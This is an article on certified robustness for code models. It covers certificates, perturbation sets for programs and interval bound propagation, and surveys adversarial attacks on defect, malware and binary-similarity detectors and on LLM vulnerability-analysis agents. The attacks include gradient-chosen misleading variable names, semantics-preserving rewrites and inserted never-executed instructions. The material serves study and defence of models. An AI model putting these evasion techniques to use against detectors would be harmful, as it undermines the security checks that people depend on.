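# Certified robustness for code models: can formal guarantees cover discrete edits to programs?

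## What a robustness certificate promises, and what changes when the input is a program

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model gives the same answer for every input in a stated set around a given input. Researchers developed such proofs for image classifiers in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. A network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to see. Models that read computer programs have the same weakness. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, show a short C function with a memory defect that CodeBERT, a neural network pre-trained on source code, flags correctly. When they rename two of the function's parameters and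 change nothing else, CodeBERT no longer reports the defect.

Many defences hold only against the attacks their designers had in mind. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that attackers broke six of the nine defences due to be presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference months before it took place. A certificate can avoid this problem because its proof covers every alteration in a stated set, including those no attacker has tried yet. However, someone has to choose that set, which is hard to do for programs.

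### The guarantee and its measures

Let f be the model, x an input, and N(x) the perturbation set, meaning the set of altered inputs that the certificate covers. The certificate is the statement

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x).

In most work, N(x) is a ball, the set of all inputs within some distance r of x. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define the true radius at x as the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a large network, so a certification method returns a smaller number, the certified radius, with a proof that no answer changes within it. If the nearest program with a different answer is four edits away, the best possible certified radius is three. A method that can prove a radius of only one is still correct, but its bound is loose.

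A method is sound if it never issues a certificate when the set contains an input with a different answer. It is complete if it also never withholds a certificate that the model deserves. A certificate is a guarantee only if the method is sound, but completeness is optional and hard to achieve. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that complete verification is NP-complete, so in practice running times grow very quickly with the size of the network. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would find. Most practical methods are therefore sound and incomplete, and when one of them withholds a certificate, either an answer-changing input exists or the proof technique was too weak. An attack that succeeds with four edits proves that the true radius is no larger than four, while a certificate gives a lower bound,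 and the true radius at that input could be anywhere between the two.

Some certificates hold with certainty. They come from deterministic verification, which computes bounds on the network's output for the whole perturbation set at once, usually layer by layer. Others hold with probability 1 − α for some small α. These come mostly from randomized smoothing, which replaces the original model (the base classifier) with the majority vote of its answers on randomly altered copies of the input. Since no one can run the base classifier on every possible altered copy, the certifier estimates the vote from a sample, which may be unrepresentative. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set α to 0.001 and estimated the vote from 100,000 samples per image. The 0.1% is the chance of an unlucky sample, whatever the attacker does, and across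 10,000 inputs it allows for about ten false certificates. The guarantee covers only the voting model, so a developer who deploys the base classifier instead has no guarantee.

When the vote is too close to call, the procedure abstains. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' prediction routine abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples each and on 1% with 10,000, so the abstention rate depends partly on how much computing time is used.

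Results are usually summarized as certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as failures. Certified accuracy falls as r grows. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best noise setting for each radius. The classifier that certified 49% had an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Some studies instead report the mean certified radius over the test set, counting each misclassified input as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against this practice. The mean can hide how the radii are distributed. A model that certifies radius 2 on all of ten inputs has the same mean as one that certifies radius 20 on one input and nothing on the other nine.

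Unlike a certificate alone, certified accuracy includes a check against the true label. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the same class with a vote share of 0.75. Every input receives a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. More troubling, they point out that an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate for the wrong answer. Researchers can discard such cases from a test set because they know the correct labels. A company that runs the model on new code doesn't know the labels, so it learns from a certificate only that nearby inputs get the same answer, which may be wrong.

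### From images to programs

A code model is a neural network that takes a program as input. Some code models generate code, but the meaning of "the same answer" is clearest for models that assign a label. In defect detection, the model predicts whether a piece of code, usually a single function, contains a bug or a security hole. In clone detection, it predicts whether two pieces of code do the same job. In malware detection, it reads an executable file as a string of bytes and labels it benign or malicious.

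The definition of a certificate applies unchanged to all three tasks, but the ball does not carry over. An image classifier's input is a fixed-length list of numbers, so we can subtract one image from another and measure the difference with a norm. The radii in Cohen and colleagues' experiments are Euclidean lengths. A radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change from black to white, or a hundred pixels to change by about a tenth of the full range each.

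Programs vary in length, and their elements are not quantities. In a four-byte example from Huang and colleagues, a ball of the kind used for images would have to include the result of adding −0.09 to the first byte and 0.07 to the second, but the resulting values are not bytes. Restricting the ball to valid sequences of equal length and comparing them position by position also works poorly, because inserting one byte near the front and dropping one at the end shifts everything in between, so two almost identical files look very different. Huang and colleagues instead measure edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other.

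A small enough change to an image's pixels is invisible, so it leaves the true label unchanged. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) observe in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* that code has no equivalent of an invisible change. Anyone reading a program can see that a variable has been renamed, and changing a single character can stop the program from compiling. Choosing a different distance measure does not make edits to code invisible. The paper instead allows the attacker only semantics-preserving edits, which change the program's text but not what it does.

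The distance between two programs can be a poor guide to how differently they behave. Suppose a C function has 100 tokens, where a token is one word, number, operator or punctuation mark. Seven of its names are identifiers, which programmers choose for variables, functions and types. That is a typical number, since Han and colleagues count an average of 6.55 per sample in their defect-detection data and 8.20 in their clone-detection data. If one identifier, a local variable called `buf`, occurs 12 times, renaming it to `input_buffer` throughout changes 12 tokens but leaves the function's behaviour the same.

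This edit has an identifier distance of 1, because that metric counts the distinct identifiers renamed, however often each one occurs. Its token edit distance is 12, because every occurrence needs its own substitution and the old text contains no copies of the new name to reuse. Its character edit distance is 108, with nine insertions at each of 12 places. The table compares this edit with three others to the same function.

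| Edit | Identifier distance | Token edit distance | Character edit distance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `buf` to `input_buffer` | 1 | 12 | 108 | same |
| Rename `buf` to `buf2` | 1 | 12 | 12 | same |
| Insert `int unused = 0;` | does not apply | 5 | 15 | same |
| Change one `<` to `<=` | does not apply | 1 | 1 | may differ |

In token edit distance the one edit that can introduce a bug is the cheapest, and the harmless renaming is the dearest. A certificate with a radius of 11 tokens would cover the changed comparison and still miss the renaming. (Many code models also split long names into pieces before reading them, so the count that matters to the network may be higher again.)

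The two kinds of ball also differ greatly in size. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^51 ways to substitute 12 of the function's 100 tokens, but roughly 7,000 ways to rename one of its seven identifiers. Running the model on all 7,000 renamings would give a complete, deterministic certificate for identifier distance 1. The count rises to about 21 million for two identifiers and nearly 10^21 for all seven. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the general rule that the number of possible renamings grows like the size of the vocabulary raised to the number of names, and real vocabularies run well into the thousands.

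We therefore have to choose what counts as one edit, for executables too. Huang and colleagues let the user group bytes into machine instructions and count one edit per instruction, because they consider attackers likely to alter whole instructions. Identifier distance goes further and treats 12 scattered tokens as one object.

### Which edits the set should contain

The simplest perturbation set for a program is the ball of all token sequences within r edits. Much of this set would not compile and so has no true label for defect detection. A constant answer there does no harm, although the certifier does unnecessary work to cover those inputs. The difficulty comes from neighbours that compile but behave differently from the original program. Changing a loop condition from `i < n` to `i <= n` may make the loop write one element past the end of an array, and the reverse change repairs the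 fault. To classify both versions correctly, a defect detector has to give different answers to programs one token apart.

Small bug fixes limit the certified radius of an accurate defect detector. Let x be a defective function and x′ its repaired version, d token edits away. If the certified radius at x is d or more, then f(x′) = f(x), so the model f is wrong about one of the two. A model that classifies both correctly therefore has a certified radius of at most d − 1 at x, which is zero for a one-token repair. Better training or a tighter proof cannot raise this limit, because it follows from the labels.

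Small repairs of this sort are common, and current detectors handle them poorly. In *PatchCon*, Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026) use 4,314 pairs of Linux kernel functions, each consisting of a vulnerable function and its version after the security fix. The two usually share most of their words and structure. Pairwise accuracy measures how well a model tells them apart. The best earlier model that the researchers retrained scored 0.2060, and their own model, trained specifically to separate such pairs, scored 0.3264. They were not studying robustness, and the scores don't show how often a model gave both versions the same label. Still, a model that did so on every pair would look stable in token distance while failing to distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code.

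Images have the same limit in principle, since changing enough pixels will turn a 3 into an 8. Image researchers avoid it by keeping the radius small. That doesn't work for programs, because even a single edit can change the correct label.

One argument for certifying against arbitrary edits is that the ball contains every semantics-preserving edit up to the given distance, so a certificate covers those edits without anyone having to define them. Huang and colleagues add that many known attacks on malware detectors accumulate local edits, which makes edit distance a fair proxy for the attacker's effort. They also view the two classes differently, because attackers want malicious files to pass as benign and have little reason to want the opposite. A detector that still calls a malicious file malicious after a few arbitrary byte changes will seldom be making a serious mistake. That reasoning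 seems sound for malware, but it does not transfer to defect detection, where the model is supposed to notice a one-token repair.

N(x) could instead contain all programs that behave like x and no others, but Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, makes membership in that set undecidable. East Carolina University's *17.11 Rice's Theorem*, a set of course notes, calls two programs equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and return the same result whenever they halt. The theorem applies to any set of programs in which equivalent programs are either both included or both excluded. Unless the set is empty or contains every program, no algorithm can decide membership correctly in all cases.

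No checker can tell, for every program, whether it is equivalent to one that squares its input. For any program a and input i, we can write a new program that runs a on i and then squares its own input. The new program is equivalent to the squaring program exactly when a finishes on i, because otherwise it never reaches the squaring step. A checker that could decide this equivalence would therefore decide whether a finishes on i. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved that no algorithm solves it in general.

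It follows that no certifier can always determine whether an arbitrary edited program belongs to the ideal perturbation set. The theorem also limits the model itself. Suppose a classifier always returns a label and gives equivalent programs the same label. Whether it labels a program defective then depends only on the program's behaviour, and running the classifier decides the question. By the theorem, it must label either every program defective or none. A non-constant classifier that accepts programs of any length must therefore give different labels to some pair of equivalent programs, so it cannot be fully robust to semantics-preserving edits, however it is trained. The theorem does not apply to a model restricted to programs below a fixed length, but this gives no practical way to build a fully robust one.

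Rice's theorem rules out a universal test for whether an edit preserves a program's behaviour, but we can still prove that particular edits do. For example, the text alone is enough to check that a local variable has been renamed at every occurrence and that the new name was not already in use. Perturbation sets for code therefore consist of listed classes of edits, each with its own argument for why behaviour stays the same. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use eight: adding dead code (statements with no effect on the result), inserting a print statement, renaming a field, a local variable or a parameter, replacing the constants true and false with equivalent expressions, unrolling a loop, and wrapping code in an error handler. They measure distance by the number k of transformations applied in sequence, and show that finding the worst sequence is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe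 makes it harder than the NP-complete search for adversarial images.

Even a list of eight calls for some judgement. A program with an extra print statement returns the same value but prints something new, so it is equivalent only if the printed output is disregarded. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found that the problem goes well beyond borderline cases. They collected 94 transformations from 28 publications that had applied them as semantics-preserving, implemented 39 of these, and inspected up to 20 transformed functions for each by hand. Of the 39, 23 changed what the code did. They checked implementations on one dataset, so the result does not prove that 23 kinds of edit are wrong in principle, but the failure rate is high for edits that only have to preserve behaviour. A certificate over a faulty list would still be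 mathematically valid, because the model's answer would be constant on the set. But it would also be subject to the ceiling described above, since some programs in the set would deserve a different label.

Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. Renaming every variable leaves any bugs in place, so a defect detector's output should not change. But the same edit can justifiably change the output of a model that guesses a program's author from its style, since variable names are part of that style.

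Consistent renaming has the simplest correctness argument of any edit and is also the most widely used. Of the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 25 apply it to variables. Han and colleagues build their certificate on it and measure the radius in distinct identifiers. For the 100-token function, that radius is at most seven. A certificate with a radius of seven would guarantee robustness to every renaming, but it would still not cover inserting a single unused variable.

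## Attack experiments: how small an edit changes a code model's answer

An attack on a code model searches the perturbation set for a program that gets a different answer. If it finds one at distance d, the certified radius at that input can be at most d − 1. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model predicts which programming exercise a short Java program solves. Renaming the variable `count` to `nil` makes the model pick a different exercise. This is a single renaming, so the certified radius in identifier distance must be zero, but the name occurs four times, so in token edit distance the example only rules out radii of four or more.

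A failed attack proves nothing about the radius. The 100-token function with seven identifiers has about 21 million versions with two of its names changed. If we try 1,000 of these at random and the answer never changes, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the versions would change it. A certificate requires that there be none, but 0.3% of 21 million could still be 63,000 programs, and a better search may find one.

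Attacks also give an upper bound on certified accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 programs correctly, and an attack that renames one identifier changes 30 of those 80 answers. Certified accuracy at identifier distance 1 is at most 50%. If a certifier proves only 20 of the remaining 50 programs robust, the other 30 are undecided because neither the attack nor the proof succeeded on them. The attack success rate is 37.5% of the 80 programs the model first classified correctly, or 50% of all 100 if the 20 it got wrong from the start count as successes. Studies differ on which rate they report.

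An attack can expose a faulty certificate if it targets the model that was certified (for example, the majority vote rather than the base classifier) and uses only edits that the certificate covers.

### The k-adversary

Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave this kind of search a general form, the k-adversary. Most of the eight transformations on their list have a parameter to fill in, such as the new name of a variable. The adversary chooses a sequence q of k transformations, together with their parameters, that solves

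max L(w, q(x), y) over all q in Q^k.

Here x is the program, y its correct label, w the model's weights and Q^k the set of all such sequences. L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The adversary succeeds if the resulting program changes the model's prediction.

Nobody can try every sequence of transformations with every possible name, so the researchers split the search in two. They first apply the transformations, producing a program sketch with a hole wherever a name or string has to go. For instance, the sketch of `if (x > 0) y = false` has holes in place of `x` and `y`. They then fill the holes using the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much each candidate token would increase the error without running the model on all of them. Because this is an estimate, the resulting program may not be the one that increases the error most.

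The experiments tested two networks that predict a method's name from its body. The first, seq2seq, reads the code as a sequence of word pieces, and the second, code2seq, reads paths through the syntax tree. F1 combines the share of predicted words that are right with the share of right words that the model predicts. On a Java dataset, one well-chosen transformation lowered seq2seq's F1 score from 37.8 to 23.3 and code2seq's from 41.4 to 24.6.

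The drop in a model's score depended heavily on how the adversary filled the hole. Giving a local variable a random new name did not lower code2seq's score, but choosing the name by gradient lowered it by 2.5 points, so a test with only random names would have missed this weakness. Wrapping the method in an error handler lowered seq2seq's score by 2.5 points when the handler's variable name was random and by 9.4 points when it was chosen by gradient.

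Ramakrishnan and colleagues also trained models against the adversary, minimizing the average of the worst loss it could cause rather than the average loss on the original programs. Running the full search at every training step would take far too long, so they prepared the sketches in advance and trained against single transformations only. Across four datasets in Java and Python, this raised the F1 score under attack by about 14 points for seq2seq and 6 for code2seq. Adding randomly transformed programs to the training data instead raised the score by 2 to 5 points for seq2seq and by almost nothing for code2seq.

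The gains partly carried over to longer sequences. Against five transformations in a row, an ordinary seq2seq model fell from 32.3 to 9.8 on one Java dataset, while the robustly trained one fell from 37.8 to 29.7. Eight transformations give 32,768 sequences of length five, and the researchers tried only a sample, so either model's worst case could be lower. Robust training makes a model harder to attack, but it does not prove a radius for any input. The robustly trained code2seq still lost 12 points to a single transformation on the first Java dataset. The researchers suspect this happens because one edit to a program can alter many of the paths that code2seq reads.

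### Predictions that change without a search

Models can fail even when nobody is looking for a harmful edit. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, applied six transformations to Java methods, one place at a time, and gave renamed variables neutral names such as `var0`. They again used method name prediction as the task, and tested code2seq, the older, related code2vec, and GGNN, a network that takes the program as input in the form of a graph with links for data flow. On 2.8 million transformed methods, the share of predictions that changed ranged from 26% to 73%, depending on the model, the dataset and the edit. Swapping two independent statements produced both the lowest rate, for GGNN trained on the largest dataset, and the highest, for code2vec trained on the smallest.

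Many of these changes replaced one wrong name with another, and a model that composes a name out of words has many more ways to change its answer than a detector with two labels. Only changes to correct predictions matter for certified accuracy, and these were less common. When the first prediction was correct, GGNN changed its answer in 1.9% to 8.6% of cases, compared with 10% to 43% for code2vec.

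For one of the six edits, Rabin and colleagues inserted a single unused string declaration at a random place in each method. This changed the prediction for 28% to 46% of methods. A certifier whose perturbation set includes this insertion can therefore certify at most 54% to 72% of the methods, however good its proof technique. This limit cannot be calculated for the other five edits, because a method with many variables contributes many transformed copies to the count.

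The study also found that a larger identifier distance made code2vec and code2seq more likely to change their answers. In methods with at least four variables, renaming a quarter of them changed 63% of code2vec's predictions on the smallest dataset, and renaming three quarters changed 75%. For code2seq the share rose from 54% to 71%, while GGNN's stayed at about 30%.

Later attacks search for the names most likely to change the model's answer. MHM renames identifiers using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one according to its effect. ALERT also edits only variable names, but it draws candidates from a language model so that they look natural in context, and it starts with the variables that most affect the target model's confidence. CODA replaces constructs such as loops and branches with equivalent ones and then renames identifiers,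 guided by the differences between the program under attack and similar programs that get another label. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes Strike, which also edits structure first and names second. Every program that MHM or ALERT produces lies within some identifier distance of the original, but CODA and Strike can produce programs that renaming alone cannot reach.

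An attack's success depends on its search method as well as on the model. Wen and colleagues compared seven search algorithms and three ways of proposing new names, using three pre-trained models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5) on four tasks. Their best combination outperformed ALERT, another attack that only renames variables, by up to 22.57%. Some programs that withstood ALERT therefore did have a renaming that changes the model's answer.

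### Vulnerability detectors and binary code

More recent tests cover models that people might use for security work. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) rewrote the control flow and comparisons of 23,144 C and C++ functions in four ways, producing 48,182 variants. They ran some of the study's 18 language models on the originals and the variants. Splitting a compound condition into separate branches lowered performance by 1.3% on average. Negating a condition and swapping its two branches lowered it by 15.8%, perhaps because the swap moves related statements further apart. UniXCoder, a model with 125 million parameters, lost only 0.1% on average across the four edits. Li and colleagues attribute this to its pre-training, in which it learned to give similar internal representations to altered copies of the same input.

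In a separate test they replaced every variable, parameter and string with a placeholder such as `VAR0`. Average balanced accuracy, which gives vulnerable and safe functions equal weight, fell by only 1%. This small drop overstates the models' robustness to renaming, because they raised fewer false alarms on the masked code but missed more vulnerabilities, and these effects partly cancel in the average. A certificate guarantees that no answer changes, even from wrong to right. The test also tried only one set of names per function, and those names were neutral.

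Executables are often stripped of variable names before a model sees them. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six models for binary code similarity detection, which decides whether two pieces of machine code do the same thing. They made 9,565 variants of 620 programs using eight kinds of transformation. Without variable names, identifier distance cannot measure any of these edits.

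The most damaging edits depended on the model's input. BinShot treats machine code as a sequence of instructions and has no information about control flow. When the researchers rearranged a function's basic blocks (runs of instructions without a jump in or out), BinShot's recall, the share of matching pairs that it recognizes, fell from 0.972 to 0.036. The other five models each lost at most 0.067. Control-flow flattening, which routes a whole function through one large switch statement, cut the recall of Genius from 0.952 to 0.279 and that of Gemini from 0.905 to 0.294, while BinShot lost comparatively little. Genius and Gemini both use the graph of jumps between blocks, which flattening destroys.

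Uhm and colleagues also tried the opposite error, making BinShot judge two unrelated functions similar. They inserted never-executed instructions at the start of a function, choosing each one for its effect on the model's score. With a limit of 20 instructions, the attack succeeded in 61% to 98% of cases, depending on which of ten target functions it imitated. With a limit of 100, it succeeded in at least 98.9%. Successful attacks inserted 14.75 instructions on average. If each instruction counts as one edit, as Huang and colleagues allow for executables, the certified radius for these inputs must typically be below about 15.

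### Agents built on current models

Much security work now uses agents, in which a large language model reads files, runs commands and decides what to look at next. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with models including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. Each agent received the source code of a real project with a known vulnerability and had to construct an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

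The researchers chose the edits by mining about 2,000 C and C++ commits for recurring changes, such as moving repeated statements into a helper function, and keeping the 21 most frequent kinds. They excluded changes that only rename things. Across the six agents, the mean success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on the transformed code. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. Even with four times the usual budget, its success rate on the transformed code was 19.8 points below its rate on the original code.

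Combining edits lowered the success rate further, much as one would expect from the k-adversary. With three of the natural transformations, GPT-5.6 Sol's mean success rate was 34.4% when they were applied one at a time, 26.7% in pairs and 20.0% all together.

These numbers have limitations. The researchers selected tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved at least once, so the sample is not typical of vulnerabilities in general. The sample also seems small, since rates such as 65.0%, 58.3% and 53.3% would fit about 20 tasks with three runs each. If so, a difference of a few points means little. The researchers checked each transformed project by running its test suite and confirming that the original vulnerability was still there. These checks are good evidence that the project behaves the same as before, but they don't prove it.

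A more basic difficulty is that an agent does not give one fixed answer to each input. It may find a vulnerability on one run and miss it on the next run on the same code, so one failure after an edit does not establish an upper limit on any radius. Zhu and colleagues can therefore only compare success rates. When they repeated a set of tests up to nine times, the gap in success rate between original and transformed code stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Some edits improved performance, including one that raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%.

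The effect also appears in agents that repair reported bugs in whole repositories. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) tested such agents using Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, and applied random mixtures of renaming, dead code and control-flow rewrites to the surrounding code. All four models were susceptible, though unevenly, and their ranking differed between the two agent programs tested. Qwen was among the most robust in one and the most brittle in the other. Robustness seems to depend on the whole system, so a result for a model alone may not hold for a product built on it.

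### Which edits change answers most

Three of these studies tested renaming and other edits on the same models. For Rabin and colleagues, the table gives the share of predictions that changed in the experiments on method names; for Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the F1 points lost when they chose the parameters by gradient; and for Zhu and colleagues, the change in GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate under older, synthetic edits. Ranges show the spread across models. The columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

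| Edit | Within identifier distance? | Rabin and colleagues: predictions changed | Ramakrishnan and colleagues: F1 points lost | Zhu and colleagues: change in success, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | yes | 33–48% | 2.0–5.4 | −40.0 |
| Unused or dead code | no | 34–39% | 2.9–7.7 | −10.0 |
| Rewriting loops | no | 33–52% | 0.0–0.4 | −31.7 |
| Rewriting branches | no | 33–45% | not tested | +1.7 |
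| Reordering statements | no | 29–65% | not tested | not tested |

No one kind of edit is the most harmful everywhere, partly because each row covers several different edits. In the loop row, Ramakrishnan and colleagues unrolled while loops, which had little effect, whereas Zhu and colleagues turned loops into recursive functions, a much bigger change to the text. The models also take different inputs, as BinShot and Genius do.

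Results differ most for renaming. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 40 points, more than from any other edit in its column, yet the detectors that Li and colleagues tested lost only about 1% when all names were masked. The choice of names probably explains much of this difference, because a placeholder like `VAR0` removes information while a confusing name supplies false information. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names made language models more likely to give wrong answers about code with high confidence. Identifier distance treats both kinds of name alike, so a certificate in that distance has to hold for the most misleading names available, and a test with neutral names provides little evidence of whether it can.

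Renaming is also comparatively easy to undo. Zhu and colleagues let the GPT-5.6 Sol agent rewrite the code before analysing it, for example by giving variables meaningful names again. When they told it which transformation to expect, it regained 25.9 points on average on the synthetic edits but only 3.5 on the natural ones. Programmers make these natural edits every day, and a certificate for renaming does not cover them because they restructure the code.

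## Deterministic verification: bounding a network over a set of edited inputs

Exhaustive checking, which runs the model on every program in the perturbation set, gives an exact answer but soon becomes too slow. Suppose an attacker picks new names for the 100-token function's seven identifiers from a list of 10,000. Renaming one identifier gives 70,000 programs. Renaming two gives 21 pairs with 100 million combinations of names each, or about 2.1 billion programs. For this one function, a model that processes 5,000 programs a second would take 14 seconds to check every single renaming and nearly five days to check every double renaming.

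Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher used exhaustive checking on text classifiers that read one character at a time (*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, 2025). In AG-News, a collection of short news items, one item can have up to 85,686 versions at edit distance 1, and checking an item took 15 to 29 seconds on average, depending on the model. Film reviews took two to four minutes each, and articles in a fake-news dataset took 16 to 20 minutes. At distance 2, the check ran out of time on every dataset. These networks had a single convolutional layer, which slides a small window of weights along the text, and were much smaller than most code models.

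The exhaustive results also show that a good attack can come close to measuring a model's true robustness. On one AG-News model, 62.20% of items were still correctly classified after a character-level attack called Charmer at distance 1, while the exhaustive check gave a true figure of 62.07%, so the attack failed to find an existing harmful edit for only about one item in 800.

Exact verification can also split the network's behavior into cases instead of checking every input. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and its worst case over a simple region is easy to compute. A branch-and-bound verifier picks a unit that could be on or off, splits the problem into those two cases and repeats. Li and colleagues' survey *SoK* gives the worst-case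 running time as O(2^(lw)) for l layers of w units each. Three layers of 100 units allow 2^300 on/off patterns, or about 10^90. Most units stay on or stay off throughout a small region, so a verifier can usually skip nearly all the patterns. Even so, the survey lists complete (exact) methods as scaling only to small image datasets such as CIFAR-10. Interval bounds take O(lw²) time, about as much as running the network once.

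### Carrying a box through the network

Interval bound propagation trades completeness for this speed. It starts from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network learns and uses to represent tokens. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a variable may have one of three names: `buf` at (1.0, 0.2), `tmp` at (0.6, 0.0) or `data` at (0.8, 0.4). The smallest box around the three points has x₁ between 0.6 and 1.0 and x₂ between 0.0 and 0.4.

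A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. The lowest possible sum takes the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight, and the highest sum does the reverse. If l and u are the lower and upper ends of the box, b is the layer's constant term, and W⁺ and W⁻ are the positive and negative parts of its weights, then

lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,  upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

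Let the layer compute h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 2x₂ − x₁. h₁ lies between 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and 2.0 − 0.0 = 2.0, and h₂ lies between 0.0 − 1.0 = −1.0 and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so we get its output bounds by applying it to both ends of each interval. This leaves the interval for h₁ unchanged and turns the interval for h₂ into [0, 0.2].

The final score for "defective" is h₁ and the score for "safe" is h₂ + 0.5. The lowest possible score for "defective" is 0.8 and the highest for "safe" is 0.7, so the network predicts "defective" for all three names. One pass covers all three, and it would take the same amount of computation for any number of names inside the box.

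When we run the network on each name separately, the scores for "defective" and "safe" are 1.8 and 0.5 for `buf`, and 1.2 and 0.5 for both `tmp` and `data`. The smallest true margin is 0.7, but the intervals prove only 0.1, because the box includes the corner (0.6, 0.4), where there is no name. If we add a fourth name, `len` at (0.5, 0.1), the network still predicts "defective", by 0.9 to 0.5. But the larger box lowers the minimum score for "defective" to 0.6 and raises the maximum for "safe" to 0.8, so the method can't certify the prediction. A single outlying name is enough to stretch the box, and with 10,000 names it grows in every direction.

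The slack also builds up from layer to layer. Li and colleagues observe that most incomplete methods can't certify much for a network trained only to resist attacks. Researchers therefore usually include the bounds in the training loss, which pushes the network towards weights that keep its intervals narrow.

### Why a renamed variable is harder than a replaced word

A variable usually occurs more than once, which makes the bounds even looser, regardless of how many names are on the list. Suppose a score is e₁ − e₂, where each term comes from one occurrence of the same variable and can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. A consistent renaming changes both terms to the same number, so the score is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the terms as separate unknowns and returns [−2, 2].

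More generally, let n occurrences of one variable contribute w₁e + w₂e + … + wₙe to a score, with e in [−1, 1]. The true range is plus or minus |w₁ + … + wₙ|, but intervals give plus or minus |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. The two ranges agree when all the weights have the same sign and differ most when the network compares one occurrence with another. A defect detector may well need such comparisons to notice, for example, that the length a program checks is also the length it uses. For a variable with 12 occurrences and weights that alternate between 1 and −1, the true value is 0 and the interval is [−12, 12].

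The box covers far too many programs. With 10,000 names, the variable has 10,000 consistent renamings, but the box also includes every combination of names chosen separately at the 12 places, or 10^48 in total. Nearly all of these are different programs, and many won't compile. Others compile but contain a new bug, so a certificate over the box would be subject to the same limit that small bug fixes place on any accurate detector.

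Linear bound propagation, used by CROWN and other verifiers, can avoid part of the loss by carrying a pair of linear functions of the input through the network instead of two numbers. If the certifier gives all occurrences of the variable one shared unknown e, the score e − e correctly cancels to 0. With a ReLU in between, the cancellation is only partial. For ReLU(e) − ReLU(e), whose true value is also 0, intervals give [−1, 1], and the best pair of linear bounds on each ReLU still gives [−0.5, 0.5]. Verifiers designed for text also tend to give every word its own unknown, which suits sentences but discards the link between occurrences of a variable.

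### From synonym lists to string edits

Two groups applied interval bounds to text in 2019. Robin Jia and co-authors certified classifiers against synonym replacements by drawing a box around the embeddings of each word's synonyms. Po-Sen Huang and co-authors covered replacements of words and characters, including typos from hitting a neighbouring key.

Both restricted the replacements for a reason that Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain. If an attacker may change any one character to any other, the box at every position has to contain the whole alphabet, because intervals cannot express that only one position changes. Together these boxes contain every text of that length, so certification would succeed only for a useless classifier that gives them all the same label. Synonym lists keep the boxes small enough to avoid this problem. Po-Sen Huang's group instead ran each altered text through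 the first layers separately and drew the box afterwards, at the layer that pools all positions. That takes one partial run per altered text. On AG-News, there were at most 722 altered texts when characters could change only to neighbouring keys, compared with 85,686 for arbitrary single-character edits.

Renaming avoids the problem of position, since a function has few identifiers and the locations of each one are known. The certifier can draw a separate box for each of the 21 pairs and run the network 21 times instead of 2.1 billion. But the boxes are large, because almost any unused name is a valid replacement for a variable, whereas a word has only a handful of synonyms. A certifier could consider only a short list of sensible names, but the certificate would then exclude the misleading names that attackers look for.

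Many edits to programs change the length of the text, which replacing words does not. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduces a small language for describing a wider range of edits. A transformation T is a pair (φ, f), where the pattern φ picks out pieces of the text and the function f lists what may replace each piece. A specification {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)} allows each Tᵢ at up to δᵢ places that don't overlap. If φ matches common words like "are" and "at" and f deletes them, one application turns "They are at school" into "They at school" or "They are school", and two give "They school".

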